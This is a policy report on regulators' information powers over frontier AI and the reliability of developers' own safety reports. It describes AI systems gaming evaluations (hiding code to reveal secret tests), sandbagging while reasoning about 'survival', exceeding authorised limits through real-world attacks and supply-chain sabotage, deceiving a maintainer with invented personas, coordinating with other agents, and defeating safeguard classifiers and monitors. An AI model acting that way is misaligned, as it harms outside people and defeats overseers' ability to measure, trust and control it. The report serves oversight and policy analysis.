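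Ofcom also left generative AI out of the 2026 risk profiles, despite adding research on chatbots to the register. It argued that treating the subject properly would mean covering many kinds of harm and would have delayed the update. The charity replied that if Ofcom needed more evidence, it should approach the police and child protection agencies or commission rapid research. The charity did not suggest asking the chatbot companies, although Ofcom could have used section 100 to question those within the Act's scope.

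### What the Commission can demand from AI developers

Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask companies that build frontier models for the documentation they must keep, along with any additional information needed to assess whether they comply with the Act. The request must give its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and state the possible fines. A company's lawyers may send the answer, but the company remains responsible if the answer is incorrect, incomplete or misleading. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a company that was negligent, without proving that it intended to deceive.

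Article 91 is narrower than Ofcom's power in that the Commission's questions must serve the assessment of compliance, whereas Ofcom can ask a question to improve its register. A company could therefore object to a Commission question about a hazard in general. The Commission can also demand information that the scientific panel of independent experts needs for its own tasks, if the panel makes a substantiated request. Those tasks are much closer to compiling a register than assessing compliance is.

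According to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103*, the AI Office's main tool since 2025 has been the "technical compliance dialogue", and it planned to use formal powers only where dialogue proved insufficient. Engineers may speak more freely in a dialogue than in an answer that lawyers have checked. However, the fine for an incomplete answer applies to formal requests, so a company risks less by leaving something out of a dialogue.

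The first formal requests went out within six weeks of the powers taking effect. GRIP's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* reports that they went to more than 30 companies. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), summarising a report by Euractiv, explains that those requests concerned copyright, and that a separate set on security and safety went only to selected developers of the most advanced models. The exercise was therefore less useful for a risk register than the number of companies makes it sound.

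The security requests covered four subjects:

- how companies stop people or other AI systems from stealing a model, including the protection of their buildings and computers;
- what access they give to outside evaluators;
- what they do about the evaluators' safety recommendations;
- how they monitor a model's use after release.

Officials could learn a good deal about safeguards from the answers. The second and third questions are especially useful because they may lead officials to outside experts who have seen the model and can contradict the developer. None of the four questions is about what the models can do, though the Commission could request the test results in the technical documentation.

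The Commission did not name the recipients. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said it had left out some developers because it had been in close dialogue with them in recent months. Officials may therefore have formal written answers from some companies and notes of meetings with others, and the two are difficult to compare. It is unclear what the recipients replied, and the Act does not require the Commission to publish their answers, so the next public sign of the outcome may be a model evaluation or a fine.

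### Article 92 adds access to the model

If the answers are not enough to establish compliance, Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate the model itself. The Commission can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, sets detailed rules for these evaluations.

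Under the rules, the Commission can ask for access to the source code, the model's weights and the computers that run it, and for the ability to inspect and change the system's state during a test. It can also ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission must specify the technical means, the conditions and a time limit, and the developer may not impose constraints that materially impede the evaluation.

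The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would track the officials' work, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation. Otherwise, the developer could learn which questions the officials used and train the next version of its model to do well on them.

The Commission can have outside experts carry out the evaluation, either by drawing on a standing list or by appointing members of the scientific panel directly. When judging their independence, it must consider any contracts with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. That may rule out some of the best-qualified people, since much of the work on evaluating frontier models is done for developers.

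Before fining a company, the Commission gives it at least 21 days to reply to the preliminary findings. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, the Commission can order interim measures without waiting, including keeping a model off the market, based on preliminary evidence of an infringement. It can also reopen a closed case if the model's systemic risks change significantly, or if it relied on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information, for example because the company hid a bad test result.

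Like the Act's reporting duties, these powers may not reach a model that its developer has not yet put on the EU market.

### California and New York

SB 53 gives Cal OES no express power to demand information. If a company's quarterly summary is vague, Cal OES can ask for more, but the law does not expressly require the company to answer.

California's Attorney General is in a stronger position to demand information. The state's Government Code lets department heads, including the Attorney General, subpoena documents and witnesses when investigating matters within their authority. Courts don't require firm evidence of a breach first, as long as the demand is reasonably relevant to a lawful inquiry.

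The Attorney General's inquiry into OpenAI is the best evidence so far of what an American state can learn by asking. It led the company to admit that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times. Now that the state has sued, its lawyers can also demand internal records and question staff under oath. But their task is to prove particular violations by one company, so they have no reason to ask Anthropic or Google DeepMind the same questions, and a court may keep much of the evidence confidential.

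New York's Attorney General has comparable powers to investigate illegal business conduct. DIGIT could use its rulemaking power under the RAISE Act to ask every large developer the same questions at regular intervals. It is less clear whether the Act lets DIGIT send a one-off demand to a single company, although its parent, the Department of Financial Services, has its own investigative powers that might help.

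| Authority | What it may demand information for | What it can get beyond documents | Regular questions to every company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | Any online safety function, including its register | Demonstrations, tests and a skilled person's report | Yes, and it has already run two rounds |
| European Commission | Compliance with the AI Act, or the scientific panel's tasks | An evaluation of the model, with access up to its weights | Apparently, if each request serves one of those purposes |
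| California Attorney General | Investigating possible breaches of the law | Testimony under oath | No, the power is for investigations |
| DIGIT, New York | Administering the RAISE Act | Nothing express in the Act | Yes, through regulations |

### Does a regulator need to know what to ask?

All of these powers may share a weakness, because a company only has to answer the questions it receives. A complete answer to a badly chosen question can leave out the most important facts. Before July 2026, no official would have thought to ask OpenAI whether its agents were leaving notes for one another on a message board. The California Attorney General learned of the 80 losses of control in an investigation that followed a very public attack. If Hugging Face had not noticed the intruders, the state might never have investigated.

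Ofcom's success with Snap partly supports this objection. Ofcom knew what to ask because Parliament had listed the offences and the regulator's staff had spent four years studying them. Surveys and police figures also helped it judge which answers were implausible. A regulator given a "low risk" rating for an unreleased model would have much less to compare the rating with.

The reply is that a standard notice, sent to every developer on a fixed schedule, needs little prior knowledge. Ofcom did not have to know anything about a particular platform to demand its risk assessment. A quarterly notice for frontier AI could ask each company to:

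1. list every frontier model it has trained or is training, including those it uses only internally;
2. list every test it ran for each hazard on a fixed list, with the result, and write "none" where it ran no tests;
3. list every occasion on which a model went beyond the limits set for it, whether or not anyone suffered harm;
4. list every safeguard that a tester or attacker defeated, and say whether the company has fixed it;
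5. describe any dangerous behaviour that the other questions do not cover.

The third question alone would have made OpenAI disclose the losses of control it knew about. An official could have written it without foreseeing the attack on Hugging Face, because it was common knowledge by 2026 that agents sometimes do things their developers have forbidden.

Officials can also gain some of the missing knowledge by comparing companies. If nine developers report that agents have escaped from a sandbox and the tenth reports none, officials can ask the tenth how it checks for escapes, then include that question in the next notice to every developer. The objection is therefore strongest against the first notice and weakens with each round.

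However, a notice cannot directly obtain information the company has not discovered. OpenAI didn't know in early July that its agents were attacking another company, so an honest answer to the third question then would have omitted the attack. A regulator with Ofcom's power to make companies generate information could order developers to search the logs of past tests. Several developers did so after OpenAI's announcement and soon found incidents of their own. The Commission might be able to demand such a search too, but it would have to show that the results were necessary to assess compliance.

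Officials also need to know how thoroughly a company looked for harm, which was the problem with the platforms that detected none and declared a low risk. Suppose a developer reports no escapes in n test runs. If each run has the same independent chance p of an escape, the probability of seeing none is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest reasonably plausible rate, approximately p = 3/n. No escapes in 300 runs is therefore compatible with one escape in every hundred runs. At that rate, a company whose agents perform a million tasks a month could expect 10,000 escapes a month. The calculation also assumes that the monitoring would have caught any escape. A notice should ask for the number of runs and the monitoring method as well as the number of escapes.

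Officials could manage the volume of reading. Ofcom's 104 records averaged about 100 pages. If ten developers each sent 100 pages a quarter, officials would receive 4,000 pages a year, fewer than Ofcom reviewed in its first round. But they would need more technical expertise to judge the material, and companies would soon learn to write answers that satisfied officials without prompting further questions.

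The objection is hardest to answer when none of the developers tests for a particular ability. Comparing their answers will then reveal nothing unusual, and even a well-designed notice will produce ten entries marked "none". Officials could record the hazard as untested instead of low-risk, but someone would first have to think of listing it.

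## How far can developers' own accounts of their models be relied on?

A developer can answer every question truthfully and still mislead the officials who compile a register. It may report some results and leave out others, or measure a danger on a scale that no other company uses. A score may depend on how the testers chose to count. The developer may also be wrong about its own model. Laws against false statements, such as California's, do little about most of these problems because they can arise without anyone lying.

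### Old results for a new model

On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for difficult problems. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. In its safety framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety promises, asked whether Google had published any.

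A Google spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, Google added that further safety evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this new model all along.

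Google has not confirmed that, and a reasoning score does not measure danger. But even by Google's account, it had newer safety results and published only their conclusion. An official updating a register that week would have had the old model's safety results for a new model that scored more than twice as high on a hard reasoning test.

### How much published reports leave out

Several groups of researchers have tried to measure how complete developers' reports are. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Its three lead authors separately extended an earlier checklist, then revised the result after comments from specialists in testing, transparency and misuse. A report earns one point for each criterion it meets and half a point for each it partly meets. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio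 benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three frontier model reports from spring 2025 with this standard to find where developers could make their results easier to understand.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) assessed how fully 100 model cards on Hugging Face covered a set of topics. More than 90% included the model's architecture, computing requirements and evaluation metrics. Roughly 60% described unsuitable uses, and only about 20% covered interpretability, which concerns how a model arrives at its outputs. Most models on Hugging Face are far from the frontier, so these figures are weak evidence about OpenAI or Google, but they suggest that developers tend to document engineering facts more fully than limitations.

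*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on how much they disclose, is more relevant to the leading companies. Of the nine companies that took part in both 2024 and 2025, all prepared their own reports in 2024, but only seven did in 2025. The index's researchers had to compile the reports for the other two, Anthropic and Mistral. Among the six companies that have appeared in the index every year since 2023, the two that scored highest in 2023 scored lowest in 2025, so officials can't assume that a company that discloses a lot now will keep doing so.

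Reports on outside testing are uneven too. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that system cards often mention third-party evaluators only in general terms and give little detail about their methods. It also cites analyses that found the quality of reporting had declined over time.

*Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a way to summarise published evaluations, warns that completeness scores measure how well a company documented a test, not how rigorous the test was. A developer could score highly by describing a very easy test in full detail. None of these studies can count the tests that a company ran but never mentioned, because they rely on what the company published.

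### Scales that differ between companies

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels, High and Critical. For biological and chemical weapons, a model is High if it gives novices with basic technical training meaningfully more help in making a known threat than the tools available in 2021. It is Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it can complete the whole process of making a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention.

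Anthropic also has two thresholds for these weapons. CB-1 concerns known weapons and CB-2 concerns novel ones, so OpenAI's High looks equivalent to CB-1, and its Critical to CB-2. But OpenAI would call a model Critical if it could produce a known, regulated pathogen by itself, while the same model might remain below CB-2 because the pathogen isn't new. Findings also depend on the baseline, since a company that compares its model with today's internet will find less added danger than one that compares the same model with the tools of 2021.

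OpenAI's levels do not match California's law, SB 53, either. OpenAI designed them around "severe harm", which means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. SB 53's threshold is more than 50 people or $1 billion. OpenAI says its safeguards also address many smaller harms, but its levels may not cover a model that could help someone kill 200 people, which would be a catastrophic risk under SB 53.

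Even within one company, the same label can rest on different amounts of evidence. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the High level in cybersecurity, but treated it as High as a precaution because it had passed all three of the company's warning tests. A company that waited for definitive evidence would have given the same model a lower label.

A single number might seem easier to compare. At the end of November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on AI capabilities based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability p to each correct token in turn, the perplexity over N tokens is

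perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × sum of ln p)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, but this figure depends on how the developer divides text into tokens. Suppose another company's model predicts the same passage equally well overall, but divides it into 150 tokens instead of 100. Its perplexity is 8^(100/150), or 4, which makes it look twice as good as the first model when it is no better.

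OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepted that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI's published values also come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

### What did "High" require of OpenAI?

Companies also interpret their own scales. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, the Midas Project accused it of breaking its own framework, and therefore SB 53, which makes large developers follow the frameworks they publish. The framework's safeguards for a model that is High in cybersecurity include protection against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) "for large-scale internal deployment". The Midas Project argued that OpenAI did not appear to have put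 this protection in place.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It said it had meant to require the protection only for models that combine High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says that OpenAI had "recently realized" the existing wording was ambiguous and would clarify it in future versions. OpenAI also told Fortune that the model had completed its full testing and governance process (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

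The framework's wording partly supports both sides. Its list of safeguards contains no condition about autonomy, which favours the critics. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said he did not find the relevant documents ambiguous after reading them. But the neighbouring column, which describes the risks, mentions long-range autonomy. A separate table lists a misalignment report as a possible response once a model has long-range autonomy, which would be partly redundant if every model with High cyber capability already needed the protection.

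Even if OpenAI's reading is right, the company had to know whether the model had long-range autonomy, and it acknowledged that it had no robust test for this. It relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, which tests work at a computer's command line, and on its own experts' judgement. In the same system card, OpenAI described the model's performance in simulated cyberattacks as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy". The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped global rankings for completing tasks independently. The California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

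The argument returned in July after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, argued that models able to work by themselves for days clearly had long-range autonomy, and asked where the safeguards were. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …*, also reported claims that the models had reached Critical, a level at which OpenAI had promised to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Johnston agreed but conceded that the definition, which requires exploits "of all severity levels", left room for dispute. The attack involved newer models, so it did not settle whether OpenAI had been right about GPT-5.3-Codex.

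By 19 August OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Two weeks later it designated a model called Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, its first model at that level.

xAI has also read a rule of its own narrowly. Its framework prohibited the deployment of any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week after publishing this version, the company released a coding model that had scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding, as Gallagher recounts. An official who had filled in the "safeguards" field from either company's framework would have recorded protections that the company did not think it had promised.

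### When the score depends on how testers count

In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR uses the results to estimate a "50% time horizon", the length of task (in human working time) that a model has a 50% chance of completing.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. METR counts exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method the task forbids as cheating. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR (2026) therefore calculated the result in three ways.

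| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its usual method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The interval in the second row is very wide because discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The choice of method also changes the model's rank. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that on the usual method GPT-5.6 Sol is about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At more than 270 hours, it would be far ahead of Opus 4.6.

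The right figure for a register depends on the hazard. Counting cheating as success exaggerates a model's skill as a programmer, because a model that copies the answer has not shown that it can write the program. But for loss of control, the ability to find a way round the rules is part of the danger. About two weeks after METR published its results, agents running partly on GPT-5.6 Sol broke into Hugging Face, apparently to get the answers to a test. A register that held only the 11-hour figure would have recorded that kind of behaviour as failure. Recording both the range of figures and the rate of cheating would be better.

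METR published all three results, but a developer that has to report one number can choose which to report. Such a choice can arise without any cheating. In its simulated cyberattacks, OpenAI counted a scenario as passed if GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded at least once in 16 attempts, and the model passed 12 of 15 scenarios, or 80%. If a model succeeds in 10% of attempts, its chance of at least one success in 16 is 1 − 0.9^16, or about 81%, so the same ability can be reported as 10% or 81%. OpenAI stated its rule openly, and the rule makes sense for an attacker who can keep trying, though less so for one who will be caught after the first failure.

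### What developers don't know themselves

A company's tests may give wrong results because the model recognises that it is being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately underperformed (known as sandbagging) on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry. In some cases the model reasoned about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment. OpenAI published these findings in the model's system card. If a model did this and its reasoning was not visible, a developer could report a falsely reassuring score in good faith.

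OpenAI's framework suggests responding to sandbagging either by using testing methods that overcome it or by assuming a cautious upper limit for what the model could do. Both depend on someone suspecting sandbagging. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about its test environment. If future models show much less misbehavior, METR may become more worried about catastrophic misalignment, because the models might have learned to avoid detection. METR believes a traditional pre-release test can't rule this out, because testers would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

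OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI discovered them during limited internal use of a model trained for very long tasks. It paused access to the model and used what it had learned to build new tests. An honest report based on the earlier tests would have omitted these failures.

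For biological weapons, tests are even further removed from the real danger. Developers mostly ask models questions about laboratory work, and the results conflict. GPT-5.3-Codex scored above the typical expert on a set of virology problems but below the typical expert on a set about finding errors in common laboratory procedures. Neither result shows whether a novice could do the work in a laboratory with the model's help.

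In a randomised trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. During the summer of 2025, they divided 153 novices into two groups, one that could use the AI models of that time and one that had only the internet. Both groups attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble making a virus from genetic material. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the whole sequence, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%).

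The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. Hong and colleagues combined the results and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have cut novices' success rate by about a quarter or more than doubled it. The models tested are also more than a year old. OpenAI's High level for biology depends on whether a model gives novices meaningful help, and the trial was too small to settle that even for those models. OpenAI's decision to treat its recent models as High is a sensible precaution, but officials shouldn't record that rating in a register as a measured fact.

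### What a report on internal use should contain

Some of these problems would be smaller if developers had to answer more precise questions. The American laws require summaries of internal-use assessments but do not specify their contents. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, April 2026) proposes a list of disclosures. It covers any model that does "privileged" work inside the company, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining important infrastructure. Models that the public can also use would count, so a company could not leave out its most powerful internal assistant on the grounds that customers have a version of it.

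| Category | What the developer would report | Register field it could help fill |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones; scores on tests of AI research; share of internal computing they use | Capability level |
| Usage | Their tasks; how long they work without human steering; share of changes to the training process that an expert reviews | Hazard and pathway |
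| Safety mitigations | Monitoring and controls; attempts to make models fool the monitors; results of misalignment tests | Safeguards |
| Governance | Prohibited uses; who has access; planned responses to worrying behaviour; how often the company reviews its practices | Safeguards; date of last review |

Companies would report every 90 days, or sooner if their internal use changed significantly. They would publish a summary and give sensitive details in confidence to regulators or trusted outside evaluators. Charnock and colleagues expect most of the cost to come at the start, when a company has to inventory its internal models.

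They recognise that companies may resist the full list, so they name four priorities:

- which worrying behaviours the company monitors, and how it plans to respond;
- how the internal models' capabilities differ from those of public models;
- what safeguards are in place;
- what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how.

The short list of questions would be a great improvement on a summary with no required contents, but it omits the question about attempts to defeat the safeguards. Officials would learn that a monitoring system existed, but not whether it worked. This omission matters because a METR researcher found several new weaknesses when he spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems.

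Charnock and colleagues accept that a company could understate its risks if no outsider can check the report. But they think developers have weak incentives to mislead, because the reports create a written record that regulators can use if a claim later proves false.

### How strong is the case for trusting developers?

The case for relying on developers' accounts is stronger than the list of failures suggests, because developers have much better access to their models than anyone else. By February 2026, OpenAI had been monitoring its staff's use of its internal coding models for five months. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company was monitoring every internal deployment in which a frontier model could use tools. It also had teams of its strongest models continually try to escape from its test environments. No outside body could collect that much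 evidence about how a model behaves in daily work.

Developers have also published much that they had reason to hide. Before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI had two groups of testers try to defeat its classifier for dangerous hacking. In 1,375 hours, the first group submitted 21 "universal jailbreaks", techniques meant to get past the classifier consistently. Six worked completely and 14 partly. The second group found 132 cases that the classifier should have blocked but didn't. OpenAI published these results and concluded that the classifier still needed strengthening, but judged that the faults need not delay the release.

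Some of OpenAI's admissions have had consequences for the company beyond embarrassment. *Path to Astra* announced that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, and accepted that this required stronger safeguards. OpenAI later held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. METR credits OpenAI for finding and sharing internal incidents in which its models misbehaved. A company determined to deceive would be unlikely to send such incidents to an outside evaluator.

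The law puts some pressure on developers to report truthfully. False statements can bring penalties, and employees with whistleblower protection can report a manager who hides a result. Together with the written record, these measures make it risky to lie about an important test, since several people will usually know the truth.

Most of the doubtful cases involve judgement, though, which makes the pressure harder to resist. Holden Karnofsky helped design Anthropic's original safety policy, which could have required a costly slowdown if a model crossed certain thresholds. Gallagher reports him saying that the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", although he does not believe it led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. In February 2026, the company dropped its commitment to pause if it could not meet the thresholds. That weakened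 the policy but may have made it easier for staff to report that a model had crossed one. A government faces the same trade-off, because companies have more reason to play down a finding if it triggers expensive duties.

Legal checks are also weak, since SB 53 requires no audit. The advocacy group ARI cites the expert report on frontier AI that Governor Newsom commissioned, which called for independent verification and used the tobacco industry as an example of how companies can distort public understanding despite the available evidence.

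Outside evaluators help, but they may need the developer's permission to publish their reports. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR made no changes to its conclusions and understood the review to be about confidential information. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on non-public material, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR also relied partly on test scores supplied by OpenAI in judging that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

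Officials could reasonably give more weight to a developer's bad news than to its reassurances. If a company reports that testers defeated a safeguard, officials can lower their confidence in that safeguard at once. If it reports that the safeguard held, they should find out who attacked it and for how long before changing the register entry. Claims about capability need more care because announcing that a model is dangerously powerful may also attract customers and investors.

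## What does a government learn by testing models itself?

A government that tests models itself can give every company's model the same tasks and see the results directly. Britain does this through AISI, and the United States does it through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Both have tested models before release, but neither can force a developer to hand one over.

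### How AISI and CAISI get models

AISI relies on agreements with individual companies. It describes its security work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "voluntary collaborations". It agreed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025, and in May 2026 it announced a partnership with Microsoft that covers dangerous capabilities and safeguard testing.

CAISI's arrangements are similar. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic, which had worked with CAISI since 2024, renegotiated their terms to fit the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Meta is not among the five developers. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often give it versions with reduced safeguards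 or none, and specialists from other agencies may take part. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, which might let officials compare a model's capabilities against secret intelligence about attackers.

However, outsiders can learn little from this work. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that by November CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and that its staff were reporting to the White House. The White House also finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Other governments can't use CAISI's findings without seeing them, even though the findings may be independent of the developers.

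AISI publishes much more. It tests whether models can hack, help with dangerous biology or chemistry, persuade people, escape from a sandbox, copy themselves or sabotage safety research. It also attacks safeguards, and in February 2026 it described an automated way to produce universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. By July it had tested the monitors that some frontier companies use on their internal models.

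Neither institute needs permission to test an open-weight model. They tested Kimi K3 together and found that it trailed the leading closed American models at hacking. AISI separately estimated that recent open-weight models match closed models released four to seven months earlier on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. If that gap holds, when officials find a dangerous hacking ability in a new closed model in January, they can expect anyone to be able to download a comparable one by about August. No disclosure law requires a developer to report such an estimate, and a single developer would struggle to make one.

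### A simulated attack on a company

AISI measures hacking ability with 95 short tasks and with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must break into. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a 32-step attack on a company's network. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did so in 2 of 10, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

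An update in May put Mythos at 6 successes in 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 at 3. Those figures come from Tech Jacks Solutions, which could not check them against AISI's own page. With only ten attempts, a model that succeeds in 3 could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from 7% to 65%, and for 6 the range is 26% to 88%, so the apparent improvement may be chance. The network also had no active defences, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

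OpenAI had already disclosed the general danger in February, when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity. AISI added evidence that two companies' models could sometimes carry out a whole attack without help. It also compared the companies' models on its hardest short tasks, where GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4%, Mythos Preview 68.6%, GPT-5.4 52.4%, and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 48.6%. Companies that test only their own models, each with its own methods, can't produce that comparison.

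The range soon stopped being difficult. AISI spent five months building a harder one, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI announced that two models had solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded (Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). The typical successful run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra.

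OpenAI had said in September that GPT-6 Astra could attack well-protected systems by itself, so this result mainly confirmed its account. The cost was useful new information, because $168 would deter hardly any attackers. The National Cyber Security Centre, which had helped review the range's design, responded at once by telling organisations to treat any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

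It also acknowledged the test's limits. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the main ones: OpenAI's safeguards were off, no security team was watching the network, and a mistake in AISI's set-up gave the models a better starting position than intended. The models might have failed against a company with an alert security team. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports the centre's view that the simulated network may nevertheless be more secure than many real ones.

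### Nineteen actions that nobody had authorised

AISI made a surprising finding by accident in 2026. In late July it ran a hacking challenge 122 times, using seven models and two cyber ranges. It gave the agents access to the real internet so that they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations outside the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

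In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, a real person, to accept the code. When someone publicly questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm. Another agent left public messages offering to cooperate with agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it left.

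Neither developer is known to have reported this behaviour beforehand. The breaches that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July came from different tests. According to OpenAI (2026), the company learned of GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions from a government body when AISI told it on 3 August, so a mandatory report could not have included them before then. The incident adds a new pathway to harm to a register, in which an agent deceives people to get past a human check. AISI had not seen a model target real people like this before.

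AISI shares some of the blame. It had not told the agents how they could use the internet, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within the intended limits. Nobody was monitoring the runs as they happened. AISI found out on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, only because its general security system flagged data leaving through an anonymity network. AISI stopped the runs within an hour. It has since started to audit its past tests for similar behaviour, as the developers had to.

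The figures can also mislead officials who copy them straight into a register. Mythos 5 had 43 of the 122 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol had 35. Since GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions came from a single run, Mythos 5 must have misbehaved in nine of its runs, or about a fifth. The other five models never misbehaved, but they shared only 44 runs. If AISI divided those evenly, each model had about nine, and a model that misbehaves 28% of the time would still have a 5% chance of behaving well in all nine. Officials shouldn't record those five as safer than Mythos 5 on this evidence.

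### When AISI and OpenAI ranked the same models differently

AISI then built a test for this kind of behaviour. It gave models difficult hacking challenges in a simulation where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated the outside world, so the models being tested could not reach real systems. AISI counted how often each model carried out a supply-chain attack, which means hiding malicious code in software that other people will install.

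GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI had again switched off the cyber classifiers. AISI's technical report, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), notes that GPT-5.5 had a smaller sample and that some rates might have been higher with longer runs.

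OpenAI disclosed part of this before AISI did. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), released on 3 September, summarises AISI's findings, and AISI published its own account on 28 September. But the card's summary of the test gives no figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, while its overview describes Astra as better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. Only AISI's publication showed that Astra had carried out these attacks more than four times as often as Sol.

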